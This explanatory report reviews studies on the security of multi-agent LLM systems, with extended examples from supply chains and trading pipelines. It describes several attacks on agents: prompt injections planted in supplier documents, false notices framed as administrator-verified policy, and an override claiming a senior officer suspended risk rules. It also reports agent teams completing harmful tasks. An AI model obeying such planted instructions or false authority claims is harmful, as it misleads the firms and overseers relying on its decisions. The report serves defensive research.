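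In many systems, voters make some mistakes independently and others together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine voters and a shared failure that occurs in some fraction of cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a common input misleads every voter in one case in ten, and that otherwise each voter errs independently with probability 0.1. The probability of a wrong majority is then 0.125 with three voters and 0.101 with nine, and adding more voters can never bring it below 0.1.

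In the same model, summarising votes makes a wrong result more likely. If nine independent voters each err with probability 0.2, a direct count gives a wrong majority with probability 0.020. If three lead agents each collect three votes and pass on only the majority verdict, that probability rises to 0.030, because a 2–1 result counts as much as a unanimous one.

### How independent the agents' mistakes are

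Different language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked groups of models which of two answers was better and measured how strongly their errors correlated. They converted the average correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main group consisted of five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges. Their average correlation was 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were less independent. Their correlation was 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right in 93.3% of cases, compared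 with an average of 92% for the individual models. On a second dataset, the vote scored 68% and the individual average was 71%.

Answers from copies of one model vary even less. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model. By the formula above, three copies are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.5 independent voters.

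A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison somewhat favours the best model, since a company has to choose its model before it sees the results. Still, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, and the vote often produced a different one.

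These studies measured ordinary mistakes, but Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors deliberately. They ran three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, on questions that require facts from several documents. They either put the error in the task input that all the agents shared or gave it to one agent. Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the agents shared the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

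The largest model was the most accurate on clean questions, but shared errors still reduced its accuracy by 21 to 33 points. The loss also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, where agents exchange messages directly, and from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

A shared error reaches more agents and removes their independence, so the experiment cannot show how much each effect contributes. An attacker who corrupts a common source causes both effects. The wholesaler should therefore give at least one voter a source that the others do not use, such as the depot's phone number, which would add much more than a third opinion on the same letter.

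### Testing whether the link causes the harm

An attack that succeeds against a multi-agent system might have succeeded just as well against one of its agents alone. To check, the team reruns the attack with the link between two agents removed and compares the results. It keeps the model, task, tools and authority the same, and runs both versions many times because a model's answers vary.

Yang and colleagues distinguish three possible results of removing a link between agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack misdirects shipments in 40 of 100 runs with the link in place. If it still does so in 39 of 100 runs without the link, the harm is inherited from one agent. If the number falls to 15, interaction amplifies the harm. If it falls to zero, interaction probably creates the harm, although 100 runs could miss a rare failure. This method does not suit harms such as collusion,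 which cannot exist without a relation between agents. To study those, the team has to keep the relation and vary how it works.

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether 18 models would run malware with and without a second agent. Fifteen ran it without a second agent, and the other three ran it when one was added. Most of the vulnerability was therefore already present in the individual models.

Removing a link can also break the workflow, since the receiving agent may lose information it needs. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) therefore run the test twice, once with the link deleted and once with its messages replaced by filler that suits the sender's role but carries no information. Comparing the results shows how much the workflow depends on the link itself and how much on the content of its messages. They run both versions without an attack and measure the loss of accuracy.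 When they do attack the system, they count the attack as successful only if the system had answered correctly beforehand.

An experiment needs more control conditions when harm arises from a combination of causes. The attack in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has two pieces, a key in the prompt and an injected template. The experiment covers four conditions: neither piece, the key alone, the template alone, and both. If only the last condition produces the harm, neither piece is enough to cause it alone.

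Researchers often omit the comparisons that would show whether an attack depends on the links between agents. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the attack had a single-agent counterpart, but only six evaluations ran it. Of the 36 evaluations that needed to vary a relation between agents, 12 did so. Evaluations without these comparisons may describe real vulnerabilities, but they give a company little reason to expect that changing the links between agents would help.

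### How topology changes the result

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to teams organised in different ways. They tested 13 arrangements in all, on browser, programming and desktop tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed alone and in teams of specialists.

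| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Programming (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the most dangerous team in the browser and the least dangerous in the other two environments. Hagag and colleagues suggest that each browser specialist in the star saw one harmless-looking step, such as filling in a field, while every agent in the mesh saw the whole request and could refuse it. In the programming chain, work passed from design to coding, review and testing, so a harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop results are less certain because the star and the chain differed by three tasks.

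Dividing the browser work between two specialists instead of four raised harmful completions to 38%, or 3.8 times the single agent's rate. This two-specialist team also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks than the single agent did, so it would have scored better on an ordinary performance test. Sharing memory had no consistent effect. In programming, it raised the rate of harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh.

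Results varied greatly by model. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful programming tasks and at most 3% of the browser tasks, however the researchers divided the roles. This is only limited reassurance about false messages, because the attacker in these experiments was a user making harmful requests. A model can learn to refuse to write malware, but a message giving a new depot address contains no obviously harmful request to refuse.

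### How a false statement spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted this kind of harmless-looking falsehood in the first agent's system instructions. It was a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. They then counted how many agents relied on it in each of six common frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer. The notice spread one agent at a time in chains. In stars, it spread to all the workers at once after the central agent accepted it, and in meshes it reached nearly every agent within three steps.

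In the two star-shaped frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, the infection rate depended heavily on where the error started. It was 100% in both when the error started at the central agent, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started at a worker. A worker's error had to get past the central agent before it could reach the other workers.

To describe the spread, Xie and colleagues estimate the probability sᵢ that agent i relies on the falsehood in each round:

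sᵢ(next round) = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

Here β is the chance that an agent relying on the falsehood passes it to a recipient in one round, δ is the chance that an agent drops it, and the product is over all agents j that send messages to i. If two senders both rely on the falsehood and β is 0.5, a recipient that has not yet adopted it will do so with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Repetition therefore helps the attacker, even when both senders got the claim from the same source.

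The researchers fitted this model to four topologies and found δ between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever abandoned the falsehood once they had adopted it.

They also derive an early warning condition, βρ(A) > δ, where the spectral radius ρ(A) reflects how strongly the links feed back on one another. They present it as a heuristic. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition gives no warning even though a falsehood can still travel from the first agent to the last.

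The near-total spread also depended on planting the false claim in an agent's system instructions, which few outsiders can edit. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted the claim as an ordinary message. The plain claim rarely corrupted the final result, although it did so in 46.7% of runs in one MetaGPT setting. When they framed it as company policy or as verified by an administrator, the success rate rose to between 85% and 100% in five frameworks and between 31.7% and 51.7% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both connect their agents in a star pattern, so one could not have predicted the difference between them from the links alone.

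The researchers also argue that late corrections are harder. In their test, a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. These averages measure how much false material has built up, which almost inevitably grows with time. They show how much more work an investigator would have to recheck, but not how often later corrections fail.

Once a false message has spread, several agents may be producing bad output, and the worst of it may come from an agent that merely received the error. Yu and colleagues tested a way to distinguish the source from the agents it affected. They disabled one agent's function and compared each agent's work with a normal run. Blaming the agent whose work had deteriorated most identified the source 43% of the time. Subtracting the deterioration that each agent had probably inherited from earlier ones raised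 this to 77% and cut the false positive rate from 23% to 5%. Yu and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and a disabled agent may be easier to find than one that repeats a plausible false claim.

A large system may have too many links to trace at once. Across the systems that Li and colleagues tested, the most dangerous 20% of links accounted for more than half of successful attacks on average. Their method ranks links using the shape of the network and the accuracy lost when they remove a link or blank its messages, without any attack results. In a customer service system, the top 10% of links covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for links chosen at random. The ranking estimates how much harm a false message on a link would do. To find out whether an attacker can put one there, the team still needs its list of who can write each message.

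## False forecasts, orders and offers in supply chains

In a supply chain, many messages come from people and agents at other companies. A wholesaler can inspect its own intake agent, but not the hospital's agent that reports the wards' glove use or the manufacturer's agent that quotes a price. The wholesaler also passes errors on to the manufacturer, which often has no better evidence of demand than the wholesaler's orders.

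### One order from forecast to invoice

Suppose the medical wholesaler buys gloves from a manufacturer, and a separate carrier delivers them. The wholesaler's forecasting agent expects the hospitals to use 1,200 cartons next month. The wholesaler has 500 in stock and 300 on the way, so it needs 400 more. The table shows how the purchase passes through six agents.

| Agent | Message | Company boundary | What a false version could cause |
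|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Hospitals will use 1,200 cartons next month | Hospital to wholesaler, for the usage data behind the forecast | Too much or too little stock |
| Inventory | We need 400 more cartons | None | A purchase of the wrong size |
| Purchasing | Please quote for 400 cartons by the 20th | Wholesaler to manufacturer | Production for demand that does not exist |
| Negotiation | We offer $9 a carton | Wholesaler to manufacturer, and back | A contract on the wrong terms |
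| Transport | Collect 400 cartons on the 18th | Wholesaler to carrier | A truck at the wrong place or on the wrong day |
| Invoicing | $3,600 is due for 400 cartons | Manufacturer to wholesaler | Payment for goods that never arrived |

The wholesaler can check the later messages more easily than the earlier ones. Before paying, accounts departments commonly compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. This catches an invoice for 500 cartons when only 400 arrived, but it would miss false bank details or a false forecast. If the hospital data overstated demand, the order, delivery record and invoice will all show 400 cartons even though fewer are needed, and the wholesaler cannot compare the forecast with actual use until the month is over.

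Companies already use agents for several of these steps. C.H. Robinson's agents handle freight from quoting to settlement. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart has deployed agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. Liang and Xu's evidence for these deployments comes mainly from the vendors' own websites. They also note that working procurement systems combine the agents with approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, so a false offer would often have to pass more than one check.

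### How a false order grows

Orders tend to vary more at each step away from the customer, which supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect. It can arise even when every firm follows a sensible rule. *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, measured it in a model with two of its usual causes, delivery delays and forecasting. A simplified model with the same two causes shows what happens to a false order.

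Each firm forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods. If Dₜ is the demand in period t, the forecast is:

Fₜ = (Dₜ + Dₜ₋₁ + … + Dₜ₋ₚ₊₁) / p

The firm wants enough stock, on hand or on order, to cover its lead time of L periods. Its target is therefore L × Fₜ, plus a fixed safety stock. This is an order-up-to policy, and *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (2019) lists several earlier studies that combined it with a moving average. In each period the firm replaces what it sold and adjusts for any change in the target:

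orderₜ = Dₜ + L(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁)

From one period to the next, the average gains the newest demand figure and drops the one from p periods ago. The forecast therefore changes by (Dₜ − Dₜ₋ₚ)/p, which gives:

orderₜ = (1 + L/p)Dₜ − (L/p)Dₜ₋ₚ

With a lead time of two periods and a four-period average, the order is 1.5 times current demand minus half the demand from four periods ago.

Suppose an attacker gets a retailer to accept a fake customer order for 100 units. The retailer orders 100 units to replace the ones it shipped. Its forecast also rises by 25 units a period, so it orders another 50 to cover two periods. The wholesaler receives an order 150 units larger than usual, treats it as demand and applies the same rule. The table shows how far each firm's orders depart from normal. The orders do not change in the periods between those shown.

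| Firm | Period 0 | Period 4 | Period 8 | Period 12 | Period 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | +150 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wholesaler | +225 | −150 | +25 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributor | +338 | −338 | +113 | −13 | 0 |
| Manufacturer | +506 | −675 | +338 | −75 | +6 |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 100, so no firm ends up ordering more than the fake 100 units in total. The harm comes from the swings in orders. The manufacturer raises its production order by 506 units and cuts it by 675 four periods later, so the larger disturbance comes well after the false message. An investigator who checked only the messages from the period of the cut would find nothing wrong.

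Signatures on the orders between firms would not have helped, since those orders are genuine and only the first message was forged.

### What real limits would change

The calculation assumes that all four firms use the same rule, lead time and averaging period, that each order arrives in the period it is sent, and that ordinary demand is steady. It also allows orders to fall below zero. A manufacturer that normally makes 400 units a period cannot cut production by 675, so it would stop production and still have surplus stock.

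Capacity limits would reduce the peaks, because a factory that can make only 100 extra units a period cannot make 506. But a shortage can distort orders again, since buyers who expect a supplier to ration its goods tend to order more than they need.

Averaging over 12 periods instead of four would also lower the peaks, to 117, 136, 159 and 185, but it would slow the response to a real rise in demand.

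The size of the first step depends on which record the attacker corrupts. The figure of 150 applies if the retailer ships the fake order, or at least deducts it from its stock record. If the attacker changes only the sales history that the forecasting agent reads, the retailer has nothing to replace and orders 50 extra units. The later peaks are then 75, 113 and 169.

Firms could also share customer demand figures, so that each bases its forecast on sales to customers instead of the orders it receives. In the original example, the peaks would then grow by 50 units per firm, to 150, 200, 250 and 300. However, every firm would rely on the same figures, so an attacker who changed them could distort all the forecasts without waiting for the retailer's order to travel up the chain.

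### How language-model agents place orders

Researchers have tested ordering agents mostly in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take time. The players pay for surplus stock and for orders they cannot fill.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the game with agents based on two DeepSeek models and two GPT models, including GPT-5. Customer demand was a random whole number from 0 to 8, so there was no trend to follow. They ran each arrangement 32 times, with 20 periods per run. When all the agents in a chain used the same model, order variance rose by 74% to 82% along the chain, depending on the model.

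When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger reasoning model to a single agent above the retailer in the supply chain, orders became more variable. That agent's own costs fell, but the costs of the whole chain rose. The researchers attribute this partly to a habit also found in human players: the agents gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. An attacker might exploit this habit by deleting a shipping notice, which would give an agent even less reason to hold back on new orders.

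The researchers also tried an ordinary formula that adjusts stock targets to a moving average of recent demand. It produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect (p = 0.37). This seems to conflict with the derivation above, possibly because their formula capped each order and did not allow negative ones. A company that wants stable orders should compare its agents with conventional software before letting the agents place orders.

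Agents' attitudes to risk also affect how much they amplify demand. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, compared agents that feared running out of stock, agents that balanced the costs of shortages and of holding stock, and agents that accepted shortages to keep stock low. The fearful agents amplified demand most and the balanced ones least. The researchers fixed these attitudes at the start. If a message such as a false rumour of a shortage could change them, an attacker could provoke large orders without forging any, but the experiment did not test this.

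### Large orders without an attacker

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran each setup 30 times for 25 weeks with identical customer demand to see how much the agents' behaviour varied. The last column gives the standard deviation of total cost as a percentage of the average.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
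|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Supply chains run by an untrained Qwen-3 4B cost 77% less than those run by teams drawn from more than 100 students, and those run by GPT-5 mini cost 33% less. But GPT-5 mini's most expensive run cost more than twice its average, even with no attacker involved.

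Long and colleagues call the growth of this instability the agent bullwhip. To separate it from the ordinary kind, they divide the variance of an order q into two parts, where D is the path of customer demand:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

Orders vary partly because demand changes and partly because the agents' own decisions differ between runs, even when demand is the same. In one experiment, the researchers held demand constant at four units a week. Orders still varied from run to run, slightly at the retailer and much more at stages further up the chain, and the differences grew over time.

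This makes a false order harder to notice. If a factory agent sometimes places a very large order for no external reason, staff will learn to treat them as noise. Monitoring is likely to work better near the retailer, where runs without false messages resemble one another and an extra 100 units would stand out.

Long and colleagues sampled the same model repeatedly and took the most common answer, but the instability remained with both 10 and 100 samples. The samples all shared the same poor ordering policy.

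Training worked better, but only when it used experience from the whole chain. The researchers simulated many games, compared their costs and adjusted one shared model to favour the decisions that had led to lower costs. When they trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no training. Independent companies may find the shared method awkward because it requires them to pool cost data that they would normally keep secret.

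A spending limit is much simpler. The researchers capped each agent's total spending at a level tied to total customer demand. For untrained Qwen-3 4B, this reduced the highest cost by 45% and the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. The effect on average cost is less clear, because the paper reports a saving of 22% in one place and 3% in another. The cap should also limit the damage from a false order, as the shipment cap did in the depot example, but the experiment did not test this. A cap set for normal demand could block a justified emergency order.

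### Sharing forecasts and intentions

The two Beer Game studies differ on which information firms should share. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, agents that could see the other firms' stock and unfilled orders placed steadier orders. Average order variance fell from 31.4 to 13.7 with GPT-5 throughout the chain, and from 39.4 to 20.2 with DeepSeek-V3. Long and colleagues found that sharing current customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, while sharing data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

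Differences between the experiments could explain this. Jiang and colleagues used random demand with no trend and measured the variance of orders, while Long and colleagues used a sudden rise from four units to eight and measured cost. The two studies also used mostly different models. A company would have to test its own agents to settle the question. It has a security reason to share only as much information as the agents need, because each additional figure gives an attacker something else to falsify or steal.

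In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose that agents also share what they would do if conditions changed. An agent that orders 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and five fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. Neighbouring agents combine these statements into shared planning figures, such as a target stock level, and use them to guide their next orders.

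They tested this in the Beer Game with Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, over 20 rounds in which customer demand doubled at round 4. In the comparison group, agents sent their orders with a free-text explanation, as they could over A2A. The new protocol reduced total cost from $7,300 to $4,251 (41.8%), and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. Statements in ordinary language worked somewhat better than numerical ones, which resulted in a cost of $4,680. Each setup had only three to five trials, so these figures are less certain than their precision suggests, especially since costs varied so much between runs in the study by Long and colleagues.

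Chopra and colleagues assume that every agent is honest and leave false statements to future work, which is a serious gap for firms that do not fully trust one another. A recipient can eventually compare an order with the goods shipped, but it cannot easily check a claim about what another firm would do in circumstances that may never arise. The planning figures also carry over from round to round, so one false statement could influence several later orders.

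### The evidence on deliberate attacks

No published experiment seems to have measured how orders change when an attacker forges or alters messages between supply-chain agents. None of the simulations above includes a dishonest participant. The reasons for concern are therefore the amplification results and an analogy with ordinary order and invoice fraud, where a forged document succeeds because staff trust its apparent sender.

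The analogy is fairly strong for a single forged order or inflated invoice. It is weaker for an attack on a whole chain, because a thief wants goods or money and gains nothing when a distant manufacturer makes too many gloves. A saboteur, a competitor or a supplier might want that result. The supplier profits when a customer's forecast is too high, and already has a legitimate channel for sending the customer market information.

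The closest direct evidence concerns documents from suppliers. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) planted instructions in material that language models were converting into structured records. The six tasks included extracting compliance data from suppliers' quotes, classifying goods for customs and writing quality-control reports. The researchers ran 3,000 attacks on five models, placing each instruction either in the source document or at the end of the prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained text that the instruction was meant to produce.

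Overall, 65.1% of attacks succeeded, including 62.8% of those on suppliers' quotes and 59.0% of those on customs documents. Attacks succeeded 57.0% of the time when the instructions were inside the document, where an outside supplier could plant them, and 73.2% of the time when they were added to the prompt. The models differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed 89.7% of the instructions, GPT-4o 55.8%, and a Claude Sonnet model 10.7% (the paper is inconsistent about which version). Three of the five models were small open-weight ones and GPT-4o is now old, so the overall rate probably overstates the risk with current leading models.

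False facts worked better than commands, which is the most useful finding for supply chains. An instruction to ignore the original task succeeded in 47.7% of attempts, while instructions to replace a true value with a false one succeeded in 74% of attempts on suppliers' quotes and 97% on maintenance records. GPT-4o accepted all of them, and even the Claude model accepted 45%. Watson and colleagues suggest that these instructions look like ordinary corrections. Suppliers also send real corrections, and the model cannot tell from the document which ones are true. Watson's team proposes comparing the value with another source.

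Their experiment ends when a single model writes a false record, so it does not show whether a purchasing agent would act on the record or an inventory agent would object. Researchers could test this by inserting one false order into the Beer Game and comparing the results with unaltered runs. They would need many runs, because the agents' own instability hides small effects. With 30 runs of each kind and the variation that Long and colleagues measured, an attack would have to raise average costs by roughly 23% for GPT-5 mini agents, or about 13% for Qwen-3 4B agents, to be clearly detectable.

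### What a leaked price limit costs

A negotiating agent can lose money even if every message it sends and receives is genuine. In the earlier glove example, the manager mentioned in an email that the company would pay up to $12 a carton, although the usual price is $9. If each carton costs the supplier $8, an order of 400 cartons creates $1,600 of value for the two sides to divide. The buyer keeps $1,200 of it at the usual price.

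A supplier that has read the email can ask for $11.90. If the buyer's agent has instructions to accept anything up to $12, it may agree, and the buyer keeps only $40. The leak has cost $1,160. In general:

Greatest loss = quantity × (price limit − price without the leak)

In this example, the leak could cost the buyer 400 × $3 = $1,200. Competition reduces the loss. If another supplier offers the same gloves for $9.50, the first cannot charge much more, and the leak costs about $200 at most. Buyers therefore most need to protect their price limit when there is only one supplier or no time to find another.

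Liang and Xu studied a different secret, the buyer's knowledge of its demand. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main setup, the seller made the goods for $30 a unit and the buyer resold them for $60. Only the buyer knew whether its expected demand was 80 units or 40. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment.

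The study's payoff formulas show how much a buyer can gain by hiding high demand. This example assumes that demand follows a normal distribution with the study's standard deviation of 10, and that the seller can make one final offer. A low-demand buyer who takes 40 units expects to sell about 36, since demand sometimes falls short, so it would pay at most about $2,160. A high-demand buyer would almost certainly sell all 40, for $2,400, so it would make about $240 if it could pass for a low-demand buyer and accept the same contract. A seller that knew demand was high could instead charge about $4,560 for 80 units, which is all the revenue the buyer expects from them, leaving the buyer with almost no profit.

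The agents often revealed this secret themselves. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6. High-demand buyers seldom tried to pass for low-demand ones, with such attempts averaging 13.8% per negotiation by the researchers' classification of the agents' reasoning. Revealing demand may not be a mistake, because a buyer who makes the first offer also does so in the theoretical solution that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark. But encrypting the demand forecast then protects the secret only until the buyer's agent makes an offer.

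A deadline may be as sensitive as a price. The researchers told both agents how much each side lost by waiting. When the buyer could wait and the seller could not, the buyer received 70.9% of the value. When the positions were reversed, it received 40.2%. The experiment changed the losses from delay along with what the agents knew about them, so the difference does not measure the effect of a leak. Still, a purchasing agent that forwards "by Friday" to a supplier may reveal that the buyer cannot wait.

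Knowing which model an agent uses could also help the other side, since a buyer that recognised the seller's model might know how hard to push. When leading models from different companies negotiated with each other, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the value as a seller, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9%. Liang and Xu did not tell the agents which model they were facing, so they did not test whether buyers would use that knowledge.

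They did find a weakness that an attacker could exploit by altering an offer. In negotiations between the weakest models, 19.2% ended in a contract that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject such deals. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Ordinary software can check the arithmetic before a contract takes effect, as Liang and Xu recommend. The same software could store the buyer's price limit, so that the negotiating agent knows only its target price and cannot leak the limit. It should also restrict how many offers the agent can submit for approval, since anyone who controlled the agent could otherwise find the limit by trying one price after another.

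## Planted information in trading systems

Trading agents read news articles and social media posts that almost anyone can publish, and they may trade within minutes of reading them. An attacker also gains more directly than in a supply chain, because someone who has bet that a share will fall makes money if a false story leads enough agents to sell it.

### From a news item to an order

Many trading systems copy the organisation of an investment firm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, had over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by October 2026.

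Suppose a false article claims that Apple has missed its profit forecast. A news analyst agent summarises it along with the day's other coverage, while other analyst agents report on social media, the company's accounts and recent prices. Two researcher agents then debate these reports, one arguing for buying and the other for selling. A trader agent turns the debate into a proposed trade, and a risk manager agent makes the final decision to buy, sell or hold. By then, all that remains of the false article may be a phrase such as "earnings disappointed", with no indication of who published it.

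Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked each role in such a pipeline. The agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, made daily decisions on Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026, or 305 asset-days. The models' training data ended before this period, so they could not have learned how prices moved during it. The table shows each attack's success rate as a percentage of the days on which it could have changed the final decision.

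| Role attacked | Message it passes on | What the attacker does | Aim: sell | Aim: buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Summary of articles | Fabricates a tenth of the articles | 21.8 | 19.1 |
| Social media analyst | Summary of posts | Adds hidden instructions to a tenth of the posts | 29.8 | 24.0 |
| Researcher | Case for buying or selling | Makes one debater argue the attacker's side whatever the evidence | 41.9 | 53.3 |
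| Trader | Proposed trade | Reverses the agent's objective | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| Risk manager | Final decision | Claims that a senior officer has suspended the risk rules | 95.5 | 98.9 |

The first two attacks require only a way to get text into the sources the system reads, without access to the system itself. The other three require access to an agent's prompt, which normally only an insider or an intruder would have. The attack on the risk manager also used an explicit order to override the rules, and no later agent could reject the result. Na and colleagues therefore do not attribute its success to the role itself. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers could give the trader the same override order, or let the risk manager veto trades but not start them.

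The trader had almost as much influence in principle, yet attacks on it succeeded least often. An honest risk manager may have rejected many of its altered proposals, although the experiment did not test this. The attack also differed from the others because it reversed the trader's intended decision, which excluded days when the system would have chosen to hold.

Adding more false news had a limited effect. When Na and colleagues fabricated 40% of the articles, the success rate for attacks aimed at buying rose from 19.1% to 28.4%. At 80% it was 30.6%, still far below the rate for the compromised risk manager. A company that lets one agent both enforce its limits and make the final decision should therefore put a separate check after that agent, even if its news sources are well protected.

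### When one false vote is enough

Na and colleagues then simplified the system to three analysts, covering the market, social media and news, and tested four ways of combining their reports. In the first, the analysts voted. In the second, they read one another's reports and revised their own, and another agent combined the results. The third passed the reports along a chain, and the fourth sent them all directly to a central decision agent. The table gives the success rates with GPT-4.1. The news and social media attacks again altered a tenth of the content, while the attack on the market analyst changed that analyst's objective.

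| Corrupted analyst and aim | Vote | Peer revision | Chain | Central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, sell | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Social media, sell | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 21.0 |
| Market, sell | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.0 | 55.7 |
| News, buy | 44.2 | 14.2 | 41.6 | 23.6 |
| Social media, buy | 51.2 | 28.1 | 44.8 | 33.2 |
| Market, buy | 9.5 | 45.1 | 57.8 | 61.6 |

The vote almost always stopped attacks aimed at selling but often failed against false news aimed at buying. This was because at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy on 44.6% of the days when a buying attack could change the result, so a single corrupted analyst could supply the one vote still needed. Without an attack, the analysts seldom agreed, and the vote resulted in a hold on 293 of the 305 asset-days.

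Corrupting both the news and social media channels raised the success rate to 68.7%. The attack still failed in some cases, presumably because an analyst who reads one false item in ten does not always reach the attacker's conclusion. The two-channel figure may be more realistic for a successful hoax. The analysts covering the two channels may read the same falsehood, since people share false news on social media and journalists report what they find there.

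All four multi-agent designs resisted buying attacks better than a single agent with the same inputs. Averaged over the three attacks, the attack success rate was 29.1% to 48.1%, depending on the design, compared with 70.2% for the single agent. Hagag and colleagues found that teams often complete more harmful tasks than one agent does, which seems to conflict with this result, but their attacker gave the whole team a harmful request, while most of the attacks here corrupted one source among several. The comparison may also overstate the teams' advantage, because an attacker who changes a single agent's objective controls the final decision, while one who changes one analyst's objective does not.

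### A different model, a different ranking

The ranking of the designs changed when Na and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-235B. Peer revision had been the best defence against false news meant to prompt buying, which succeeded only 14.2% of the time. With Qwen it was the worst, and the attack succeeded 85.4% of the time, while the rate for the vote stayed close to its earlier figure, at 43.4%. False news meant to prompt selling also succeeded most often under peer revision, at 29.0% compared with 16.7% for the central agent. The analysts may have spread the false report to one another while revising.

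Some of Qwen's figures rest on few cases. Under peer revision, it already chose to buy on 251 of 299 asset-days, so a buying attack could change the decision on only 48. Every multi-agent design still did better than a single Qwen agent, but the central design did so by a small margin (82.2%, compared with 87.9% for the single agent).

To explain why some designs resist better, the researchers proposed an Adversarial Signal Preservation Score:

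score = (1 − p) / (1 + k)

Here k is the number of extra stages that combine or revise the reports before the decision, and p is 1 if the analysts vote and 0 otherwise. The central agent scores 1, the chain 0.5, peer revision 0.33 and the vote 0. A higher score means more of a false report should reach the decision.

Na and colleagues based the score on the assumptions that each extra stage dilutes a false report and that a vote discards one. The results for peer revision with Qwen contradict the first assumption, and those for buying attacks on GPT-4.1's vote contradict the second. They devised the score after seeing the results and present it as a rough guide. It correlates strongly with the average success rates of the four designs (0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen), but each correlation is based on only four points. Across 240 combinations of model, design, attack and asset, the rank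 correlation was only 0.18. Anyone choosing a design should therefore test it with the model they intend to use, against both buying and selling attacks.

### Why a changed decision may cost nothing

The attack on the risk manager changed 97.2% of decisions on average, but the median successful attack cost the account $0 because a changed decision did not always lead to a trade. The simulated account started with $100,000, put everything into one asset when told to buy, and sold everything when told to sell. Changing "hold" to "buy" led to no trade if the account already held Apple shares, and changing "hold" to "sell" led to no trade if it held only cash.

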